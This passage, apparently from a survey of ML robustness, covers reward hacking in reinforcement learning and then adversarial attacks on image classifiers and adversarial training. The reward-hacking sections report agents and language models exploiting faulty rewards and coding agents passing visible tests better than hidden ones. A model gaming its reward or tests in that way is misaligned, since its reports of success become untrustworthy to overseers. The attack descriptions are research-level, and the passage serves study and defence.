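| Trained on proxy, penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Trained on proxy, penalty on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, maximising the proxy harmed the true objective in every task. This confirms that reward hacking occurs in these simulators, but the experiment did not vary network size, so it doesn't show whether larger networks make the problem worse. For the insulin task, Laidlaw and colleagues swapped the roles of the two rewards, making cost the proxy and health the true objective, so their result doesn't replicate the earlier one.

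In the traffic and insulin tasks, the penalty on states and actions visited achieved more than four fifths of the improvement gained by training on the true reward, but in the COVID-19 task it achieved only about a ninth. Staying close to a mediocre policy prevents disasters but can also rule out most of the possible improvement.

These figures are for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) points out that a designer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength this way. It also reports that the penalised agents still went to some states that the reference policy never visits. The method estimates $\chi^2$ with a second network, trained to distinguish the states the two policies visit, and this network had too little training to detect the problem. Training it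 for longer reduced the problem. Liu and colleagues also trained the agent against the worst true reward that would still have the assumed correlation with the proxy, which improved its worst-case results while keeping its actual true reward competitive.

Where the reference policy is poor, it may be better to correct the proxy. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a network to add a correction to the proxy, using a judge's comparisons of the agent's attempts with those of a reference policy. If the proxy preferred the attempt the judge rejected, training mainly lowers that attempt's reward instead of raising the other's. On tasks from Pan and colleagues, this took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. However, a program made the comparisons using the true reward, so the tests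 did not include judges with a blind spot, like the people who watched the robot hand.

### Penalising known exploits

The penalties that Osei gave the cleaning robot target the exploits themselves. Each patch of dirt covered, or still held at the end, counts as a cost of 1. Any patch that disappears from the sensor's view has been delivered, covered or picked up and kept, so over a whole run

$$\text{proxy gain} = \text{true reward} + \text{cost}$$

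For the agent without penalties this was $2 = 0 + 2$, and for the agent with penalties it was $3 = 2 + 1$. If designers stopped each run before the cost exceeded a limit $K$, the true reward would be at most $K$ below the proxy gain. Osei proved this but did not train an agent under such a limit.

The remedy is hard to apply elsewhere. Osei subtracted twice the cost from the proxy gain, which by the same equation leaves the true reward minus the cost. Osei stresses that the agent never received the true reward, but the penalties in effect put it back, and only designers who already know every loophole can set such penalties. Osei also used a single layout of dirt and bin, so it is unclear whether the trained robot would behave well in another room.

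### Whether stronger optimisers exploit proxies more

Pan and colleagues expect reward hacking to become more pronounced as models grow, unless designers take countermeasures. The argument is that proxies contain errors, a stronger search comes closer to the highest-scoring behaviour, and high-scoring behaviours are more likely than others to be scored wrongly.

An error in a proxy reward does harm only if it makes bad behaviour score well and the agent can carry that behaviour out. Most proxies almost certainly contain errors, given the theorem by Skalse and colleagues, but four of the nine that Pan and colleagues wrote did no harm as the networks grew. Some rewards, such as one for winning at Go, contain no error at all.

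A search selects for whatever raises the score, so errors in the proxy reward are over-represented among the highest-scoring behaviours. Suppose one behaviour in 1,000 is an exploit that scores 20, while the rest score at most 10. A search that tries 10 behaviours at random and keeps the best has a 1% chance of ending with an exploit. With 1,000 tries the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is almost certain.

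Suppose instead that the exploit scores only 8, one honest behaviour in 10,000 scores 10, and all the others score less than 8. A stronger search then makes exploitation more likely at first, but eventually nearly eliminates it. The search still ends with an exploit 57% of the time with 1,000 tries, but almost always ends with an honest behaviour with 100,000.

Ghost crafting in Minecraft, which gives reward sooner than real crafting but less in total, seems to follow this pattern. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent which reaches the later rewards often enough learns that the trick doesn't lead to them, and abandons it. A longer effective horizon thus removed the incentive to use the exploit. But looking further ahead doesn't always help. In Karwowski and colleagues' artificial environments, true reward fell less for short-sighted agents.

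Whether a search settles on an exploit also depends on how often it finds legitimate solutions. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes language models that stopped exploiting a faulty reward during training, solved problems properly for a while and then went back to the exploit. On easier problems, one of the two models never went back. When the researchers limited how many correct answers counted towards each training update, both models returned to the exploit sooner.

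Results from programming suggest that more capable models don't always exploit proxies more. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' performance on tests they can see with their performance on hidden tests of the same software. Stronger models had smaller gaps between the two, though none had a gap of zero. The models' training differed in many ways, so this comparison doesn't show what happens when one model optimises the same proxy harder.

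The argument therefore holds where an exploit scores more than anything the agent could achieve by doing the task as intended. A more capable agent can use more exploits, as with the NetHack agent that hallucinated the Oracle, but it can also score more without them. In Minecraft, this made crafting items as intended the better choice. In CoastRunners, circling the lagoon scores more than finishing the course, however well the agent races.

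## Adversarial examples in image recognition

An attacker searches for a change to a picture that raises an image classifier's loss, much as training searches for behaviour that raises an agent's score. The attack takes place after training, and it can succeed even if every training label was correct.

### Threat models

Whether a classifier withstands slight changes to an image depends on how "slight" is defined. A threat model specifies how to measure a change, how large it may be, and what the attacker knows about the classifier.

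A classifier receives a picture $x$ as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Suppose that it correctly gives $x$ the label $c$, and an attacker then adds a change $\delta$. By the definition that Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) use in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, the result is an adversarial example if

$$f(x+\delta) \neq c \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon$$

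where $f$ gives the classifier's most probable label and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The symbol $\lVert\delta\rVert_p$ stands for a norm, which measures the size of the change. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, compare attacks under four norms.

| Norm | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | How many of the numbers changed |
| $\ell_1$ | The sum of the changes, ignoring their signs |
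| $\ell_2$ | The square root of the sum of the squared changes |
| $\ell_\infty$ | The largest change to any one number |

A small black sticker is a small change under $\ell_0$ but a large one under $\ell_\infty$, while a faint haze over the whole picture is large under $\ell_0$ but small under $\ell_\infty$.

For CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of very small photographs, the most common choice is $\ell_\infty$ with a budget of 8/255. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker can raise or lower each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range. For example, a red value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108.

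The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the weights.

Clean accuracy is the share of pictures that a classifier labels correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under the strongest attack that anyone has tried. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues tested had a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

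### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example". They took a correctly classified picture $x$, chose a wrong label $l$ and searched for a small change $r$ that minimised

$$c\lVert r\rVert + \text{loss}(x + r,\, l)$$

while keeping every value between 0 and 1. The first term penalises large changes and the second penalises the network for not answering $l$. By varying the weight $c$, they looked for the smallest change that worked.

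"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reported adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly so that a network mislabels them, for every picture and every network tested. In one set, the changes made AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, label every picture "ostrich". These changes averaged 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in a standard 8-bit image.

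A network that does well on new pictures can still fail on tiny variations of pictures it already labels correctly. Researchers had assumed otherwise, and tests with random noise seemed to confirm their assumption. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, a network still labeled 51% correctly. Carefully chosen changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Ordinary and noisy test pictures don't reveal the weakness because they almost never contain the particular pattern that causes the errors.

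Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare yet lie close to almost every ordinary picture, much as there are rational numbers close to every real number. They said they did not know how common adversarial examples were.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Researchers had earlier attributed the vulnerability to the networks' extreme nonlinearity, which might let a tiny change in the input have almost any effect.

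A linear classifier multiplies each input value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. If the attacker changes each value by $\delta_i$, the total shifts by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. To make the shift as large as possible under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attacker raises a value by $\varepsilon$ where its weight is positive and lowers it by $\varepsilon$ where its weight is negative. Every term then pushes the total in the same direction, and with $n$ values and an average weight size of $m$ the shift is

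$$\varepsilon\, m\, n$$

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has $n = 150{,}528$ values. In a linear model with an average weight size of $m = 0.01$, changing every value by the full budget of $\varepsilon = 8/255$, in the direction of its weight's sign, shifts the output by about 47. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of their effects cancel out. For weights of equal size, the typical shift is then $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.12.

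Suppose the total is the log-odds that the picture shows a dog, and it starts at 5, which means a probability of 99.3%. The random change leaves the probability at about 99%, while the aligned change reduces it to almost zero, even though each value moves the same distance in both cases.

The figure of 47 depends on the assumed size of the weights, which may be smaller in a classifier with more inputs. The ratio between the two shifts doesn't depend on that size, and it is $\sqrt{n}$ when the weights are all equal in size. That is 388 for this picture but only 28 for a grey 28-by-28 image of a digit.

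Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits altered in this way with a budget of 0.25. That budget is large, but the digits are almost purely black and white, so people can still read them.

Designers build deep networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, although the networks as a whole are not linear. A common part passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If a network behaves almost linearly near a picture, the same attack should work on the network.

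### One step and many steps

To attack a deep network, the attacker needs something to take the place of the weights. Near a picture $x$, the loss $L$ is approximately

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

where $g = \nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture's values. Training uses a gradient to change the network and keeps the picture fixed, whereas the attack does the opposite. The sum has the same form as before, with $g_i$ instead of $w_i$, so the best change within the budget is

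$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes a single gradient calculation.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives the best-known example. A network called GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers changed each pixel value by at most 0.007, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look identical. On its own, the added pattern looks like coloured static, not a faint gibbon, and the network labelled it "nematode" with 8.2% confidence.

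The method is crude but still works, which is good evidence for the linear argument. However, the argument holds only close to the original picture. If it held further away, a larger budget would produce many more errors. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the method's error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, is between 63% and 69% for all budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. A long step in the direction of the gradient can overshoot because the gradient changes along the way.

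An attacker can avoid this by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this with the rule

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of a step and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns any value that has left the permitted range to the nearest permitted one. Suppose that a red value starts at 100, the budget is 8 and each step is 2. After four upward steps it stands at 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so the projection puts it back to 108. If the gradient later changes sign, the value can come down again.

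In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) compared the approaches on Inception v3, a network that classified about 78% of the ordinary photographs correctly. With a budget of 8/255, the one-step attack reduced its accuracy to 30.4%. A many-step attack reduced it to zero by changing each image toward the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

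PGD usually begins at a random point within the budget, because different starting points can lead to different adversarial examples. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several pictures. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better than PGD.

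A classifier that survives projected gradient descent (PGD) isn't necessarily safe, because the attack could miss rare inputs that are much worse for the classifier. Surviving a weaker attack is even less conclusive. A defence called defensive distillation seemed to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, until *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced three new attacks that succeeded every time. Researchers therefore test classifiers with several attacks together.

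### Attacks without access to the weights

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another, which researchers call transfer. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of a set of handwritten digits. The smallest changes that fooled the first network raised the second's error rate only from 2.1% to 5.9%. When they enlarged the changes by about 60%, it rose to 43%. Random noise of the same size raised it only to 2.7%.

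Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, which should be rare if they lay in tiny pockets created by each network's quirks. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this transfer by the direction of the change. Networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a change that goes against one network's weights tends to go against another's. When a simple linear classifier also misclassified a picture altered to fool a deep network, the two gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Shared linear behaviour therefore seems to explain much of transfer, though they admit that it doesn't explain all of it. A later section compares this account with explanations based on the features that networks learn.

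Adversarial examples can transfer between networks, so an attacker doesn't need the target's weights. The attacker trains or downloads a similar network, called a surrogate, makes adversarial examples for it and tries them on the target. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images made for Inception and tested them on a phone app that ran a different classifier, which also mislabelled them.

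If the target reports its probabilities, the attacker can also estimate the gradient by slightly changing one of the picture's values and observing how the probabilities change. Doing this one value at a time would take about 150,000 queries per step for a 224-by-224 picture, so such an attack needs a way to use fewer queries.

### Printed pictures and altered signs

An attacker who can't send a file to the classifier has to change what its camera records. Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples still work when photographed. They printed pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the cropped photographs to Inception. Each row of the table shows the share of 102 randomly chosen pictures that Inception labelled correctly at a budget of 16/255.

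| Attack | Original file | Attacked file | Photo of original | Photo of attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 85.3% | 36.3% | 79.8% | 36.4% |
| Many steps | 81.4% | 28.4% | 72.9% | 49.0% |
| Many steps, towards the least likely label | 79.4% | 1.0% | 71.1% | 60.0% |

The attack that worked best on image files was the least effective once the images were printed and photographed, probably because this process destroys the finer patterns it relies on. The attackers had not accounted for the printer or camera. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with attacks that took into account what the classifier predicted after printing and photographing. These attacks reduced accuracy to zero in many cases, with perturbation budgets between 2/255 and 16/255.

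Physical attacks don't have to be invisible, however. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit. The stickers resembled graffiti, which drivers are used to seeing. The researchers designed them by minimising

$$\lambda\lVert M\delta\rVert_p + \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L\big(x + T_x(M\delta),\, y^*\big)\big]$$

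plus a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce. Here $M$ is a mask that confines the change to chosen parts of the sign, $y^*$ is the label "Speed Limit 45", and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to penalise large changes. The average is over photographs $x$ of the sign from different distances and angles, some with altered brightness or cropping, and $T_x$ fits the stickers to the sign's position in each one. Averaging over many conditions serves the same purpose here as in domain randomisation.

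They then photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. The classifier labelled it a speed limit sign in all 15 photographs. They also filmed it from a car approaching at up to 20 mph, and the attack succeeded in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. Without the stickers, the classifier recognised the sign every time.

The attack was easier than one on a real car would be, because Eykholt and colleagues had built the classifier, so they knew its weights, and they cropped each image to the sign by hand. A car has to find the sign first, and according to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), other researchers soon showed that the altered signs did not fool the best object detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method did fool a detector.

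Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested this attack and two others on four commercial car models without access to the cars' software. They first checked that their copies of the attacks worked about as well as the originals, or better, on research models. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when the attacks were transferred to other models. However, some attacks worked reliably on particular cars and signs.

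One likely reason is that the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. To hide a sign, an attack must therefore succeed every time the car could detect it. If the attack works in 85% of frames and the car has 20 independent chances to detect the sign, the attack hides it only about 4% of the time. The same memory helps an attack that makes a car detect a sign that isn't there. Even if that attack works in only 10% of frames, it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20.

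### Whether tiny changes are a realistic threat

The stickers raise the question of why so much research concerns invisible changes. Someone at the roadside can't set individual pixels, and has little reason to keep within the 8/255 limit when visible graffiti works. Even in a digital file, the change to the panda is hard to preserve. Goodfellow and colleagues give its size as the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) describes it as too small to save in an ordinary PNG file. The choice of limit is also somewhat arbitrary. Scionis and colleagues found that nearly every defended classifier changed rank when they varied it.

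The best argument for testing classifiers on small changes is that this is a minimal test. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that it isn't rational for a classifier to respond to a change too small for a camera or file to record. A change of 8/255 is large enough to record, but a person would still give the picture the same label, so a sound classifier should too. Robustness to small changes is also easier to measure than robustness to everything an attacker might do with paint and stickers. Mądry and colleagues call such robustness a "stepping stone" towards fully resistant models.

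This reply works only if the allowed changes are too small to alter the correct label. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey that no classifier could be expected to label.

Robust accuracy doesn't measure practical danger. A classifier that fails against tiny changes will also fail against an attacker who has the same access to the model and can make larger changes, but the people attacking commercial cars had much less access. Passing the test doesn't show that a classifier is safe either, because one that resists faint changes spread over the whole picture may still be vulnerable to large changes in a few pixels.

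## Adversarial training of image classifiers

In adversarial training, designers have to keep attacking the current network, because a network that has learned to label one set of adversarial examples correctly will usually still mislabel others. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this with one-step attacks in 2014.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that give the lowest average loss on the training pictures. Mądry and colleagues replaced each picture's loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

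$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $x$ a picture, $y$ its label and $\delta$ the attacker's change. The inner maximum is an attack on a fixed network, and the outer minimum is training. If the expression is close to zero, almost no allowed change fools the network, whatever method the attacker uses.

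Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues estimated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), the many-step attack described in the last section. For CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, their training repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of training pictures and their labels.
2. Move each picture to a random point within the budget.
3. Take seven PGD steps of 2/255 each.
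4. Calculate the loss on the altered pictures with their original labels, and adjust the weights to lower it, as in ordinary training.

Step 4 treats the altered pictures as fixed, although new weights may change which alteration is worst. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this. If an attacker has only two possible alterations, with losses of 3 and 1, and a small adjustment to the weights lowers the first loss to 2.9, the worst loss also falls to 2.9, unless the second loss rises above that. The theorem assumes that the loss varies smoothly and that the attack finds the true maximum. Neither is quite true of these networks, but the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training, so the approximation seems good enough.

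A linear classifier illustrates how this training affects the weights. If the score for the correct label is a sum of terms $w_i x_i$, the worst change within the budget lowers it by $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. Training therefore in effect subtracts $\varepsilon|w_i|$ from the score for every weight. If an input value leans towards the correct label by less than $\varepsilon$ on average, this subtraction is larger than what the value adds to the score, so its weight shrinks towards zero.

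The table gives the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network in 2017.

| Attack, with a budget of 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, made for a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, made for an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |

With ordinary training, the same kind of network had a clean accuracy of 95.2%. On handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3, adversarial training gave a clean accuracy of 98.8% and a robust accuracy of 89.3%. Network size mattered a great deal, and small networks trained against PGD gave every picture the same label, although they could learn the task well without an attacker. Mądry and colleagues explain that the boundary between two classes has to be more complicated if it must go around a whole region near each picture instead of a single point.

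### Cheaper attacks and a sudden collapse

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into repeated gradient calculations. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs only one per image and works well with small budgets. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trained CIFAR-10 networks with FGSM and tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks described below. Robust accuracy was 74.72% at a budget of 2/255 and 61.58% at 4/255. At 8/255 it was 0.00%, though clean accuracy was 84.89%.

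Catastrophic overfitting occurs when a network trained against FGSM, a one-step attack, resists that attack but fails against many-step attacks. FGSM changes almost every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount, so it tests only the corners of the permitted region. Training can lower the loss at those corners while leaving errors between them, which a many-step attack then finds. The training loss does not reveal this failure because it is measured only on the one-step attack. That attack is a proxy for the worst case, and the network does well on it while failing the true objective, much like an agent trained with a flawed reward.

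Adding random noise before the step, or changing the shape of the step, can prevent the collapse. Three methods that do this reached robust accuracies between 35.77% and 42.43% at a perturbation size of 8/255. But the accuracy of one of them fell to zero at 10/255, so such changes may only raise the perturbation size at which training fails.

The same thing happens with attacks that change only a few pixels. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) trained three kinds of network with a one-step attack on up to 20 pixels, and the networks' robust accuracies were 0.0% to 0.8%. Training with a smoother loss raised them to 58.9% to 78.6%.

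### Balancing the two accuracies

A picture can count against robust accuracy in two ways. The network may get it wrong without any attack, or it may get it right but change its answer under attack. For Mądry and colleagues' network, the first group is 12.7% of the pictures and the second is 41.5%. TRADES, a training method from 2019, gives each group its own term in the loss:

$$-\log p_y(x) \;+\; \beta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} \text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\big\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

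Here $p(x)$ is the network's list of probabilities for picture $x$, and $p_y(x)$ is the probability it gives to the correct label. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second penalises changes in the network's probabilities under attack, whether or not the original probabilities were right. A larger $\beta$ usually increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) goes further and drops the worst case as the training target. The method draws several adversarial versions of each picture and gives less weight to those with higher losses. With the simplest setting, versions with losses of 1, 2 and 4 would get about 71%, 26% and 3% of the weight. This makes the network more likely to withstand a small random change to the picture. That may suit a designer worried about noise, but attackers don't choose changes at random,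 and ordinary networks already withstand most random noise.

### Overfitting and generated pictures

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, and adversarial training goes over them many times. After a while, robust accuracy keeps rising on those pictures but falls on new ones, often while clean accuracy is still improving. This is called robust overfitting. Unlike the one-step collapse, it also affects networks trained with strong attacks. Early stopping is a simple precaution. Designers hold some pictures back, attack them at intervals during training and keep the weights that were most accurate on them. This usually lowers clean accuracy a little, because training stops before clean accuracy has peaked.

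More pictures are a better remedy, and they don't have to be real. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used image generators to produce hundreds of millions of new CIFAR-10 pictures. They trained their best networks on a mix of one real picture for every seven generated ones. Another network, trained only on generated pictures, still reached a robust accuracy of 71.7% and a clean accuracy of 93.27%, and it beat the best earlier network on both the robustness and efficiency measures they compared. Picture quality also matters, because networks trained on poor imitations stop improving sooner.

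### Defences that hide the gradient

Many defences seemed to work better than adversarial training but then failed against new attacks. A common reason is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless for finding adversarial inputs, but the classifier still misclassifies them.

A defence can make PGD fail without removing any adversarial examples. Suppose a designer multiplies all of a network's final scores by 100 before converting them into probabilities. This doesn't change which score is highest, so the network gives every picture the same label as before and has exactly the same adversarial examples. But if the correct label led by 2 points, it now leads by 200. Its probability is so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to 1, and the gradient of the loss becomes zero. PGD uses that gradient to decide how to change the picture, so it stops changing it. Defensive distillation,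 which seemed to work until 2016, failed for much the same reason.

Other defences round the pixel values, compress the image or add random changes before classification. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, and random changes make each gradient unreliable.

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. If the defence multiplies the scores, the attacker can use the scores instead of the probabilities. If it uses rounding, the attacker can run the real defence forwards but calculate the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced it. If it is randomised, the attacker can average over many random changes to get a usable gradient. Some attacks don't need gradients.

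*Keep It Real* (2025) used attacks of this kind on defences that compress and reconstruct each picture before classifying it. The robust accuracy of one defence, Hyperprior, collapsed. Defences that reconstructed more realistic pictures lost only a little accuracy, so their robustness probably did not come mainly from hiding gradients.

One warning sign of masking is accuracy above zero under an attack with a budget of 255/255, since that budget lets the attacker replace a picture with any other. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which studies networks that read marked ballots, found one that still had 16% accuracy under such an attack, which means the attack had failed. Another warning sign is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, because the white-box attacker has strictly more information. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) found this pattern in two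 earlier defences.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing a new attack for every defence takes skill and time, and the results are hard to compare. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and one changes square patches at random without using gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

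The choice of attack greatly affects the measured robust accuracy. In the experiments on one-step training, the network with the best repair had a robust accuracy of 51.31% under PGD with 50 steps but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It restricts entries to keep out defences that mainly block gradients, and it accepts results from adaptive attacks where AutoAttack may have overestimated a model's robustness. The table shows the most robust model in each category, as reported in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

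| Dataset | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 ($\ell_\infty$) | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 ($\ell_2$) | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 ($\ell_\infty$) | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 ($\ell_\infty$) | 78.80% | 62.12% |

These were the best results on RobustBench in July 2026, but the newest model listed there dates from 2024, so better results may exist elsewhere. The ImageNet figure is not directly comparable with the CIFAR figures, because its budget is half as large. The leading CIFAR-10 model still gets a quarter of the pictures wrong under attack, although Mądry and colleagues wrote in 2017 that their findings suggested "secure neural networks are within reach".

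Even these figures are upper limits, because a better attack could lower them. Scionis and colleagues point out that AutoAttack doesn't show how close it has come to the worst case. They selected other combinations of attacks and tested them on 13 defended models. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, their combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13, often with fewer queries to the model. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports a similar problem with attacks that change only a few pixels. Across its CIFAR-10 tests, a new attack fooled the networks on 455 pictures that the standard set of attacks missed, while the standard set succeeded on 263 that the new one missed.

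### How far larger networks can go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computing power alone would solve the problem. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures, and fitted formulas to the results. For pictures of perfect quality, their main formula has the form

$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training pictures and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains.

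The formulas showed that the previous record holder was too large for its amount of training data. A network less than a third of its size beat it by about one percentage point with the same computing budget. With a larger budget, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71%, a gain of about three points.

In the longer forecast, robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited data and computing power. Reaching that level would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The exact figure is not very reliable because it extends the curve far beyond any network trained in the study. It also assumes the same training method and type of network, and a better method could need far less computation.

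To see why perfect robustness seemed out of reach, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 adversarial pictures that had fooled their best network, and got about 64% right. GPT-4 got 44% right. If people also labelled the other 7,371 test pictures correctly, human accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the pictures as invalid, because the attack had left no recognisable object of the labelled class. Of these, 39% seemed to show something else, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer for them as the network did. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

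Three researchers are a very small sample, and they had misread more than a tenth of the same pictures before the attack, so the attack can't explain all their mistakes. The changes were also chosen to fool the network, not people. The close match between 90.46% and the predicted limit may therefore be partly a coincidence. But the invalid pictures still matter, because they show that part of the failure lies in how the test is specified. The threat model assumes that the correct label stays the same everywhere within the budget. If an attack turns a blurry horse into something that looks like a deer, the benchmark still counts "horse" as correct. Preliminary results suggested that attacks during training also create invalid pictures, in which case the network is trained on some wrong labels.

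The present record came from a change made after training. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) added a filter before each activation function in trained networks, including the one with 73.71% robust accuracy. The filter uses the mean and standard deviation of each channel's values over the training set. It replaces values close to the mean with the mean itself and leaves other values unchanged. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about what the picture shows, but an attacker can use them. The filter raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.71% to 75.28%, and on ImageNet from 59.56% to 62.12%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

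Amini and colleagues add the filter only after training because it passes no gradient for values near the mean. This could also weaken gradient-based attacks, so the measured gain may overstate how much the filter improves robustness. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack, which partly guards against this error, but the gain of 1.57 points is small enough that a better attack could erase it.

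### What robustness costs

Papers on robust classifiers rarely report how accurate the same network is with ordinary training. Bunzel compared all 186 adversarially trained models in four categories on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points. The first comparison includes only models for which Bunzel found a published result for exactly the same architecture.

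| Dataset and budget | Against the same architecture | Against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 ($\ell_\infty$) | −7.92 | −12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 ($\ell_2$) | −4.04 | −7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 ($\ell_\infty$) | −13.96 | −29.47 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 ($\ell_\infty$) | −8.52 | −17.88 |

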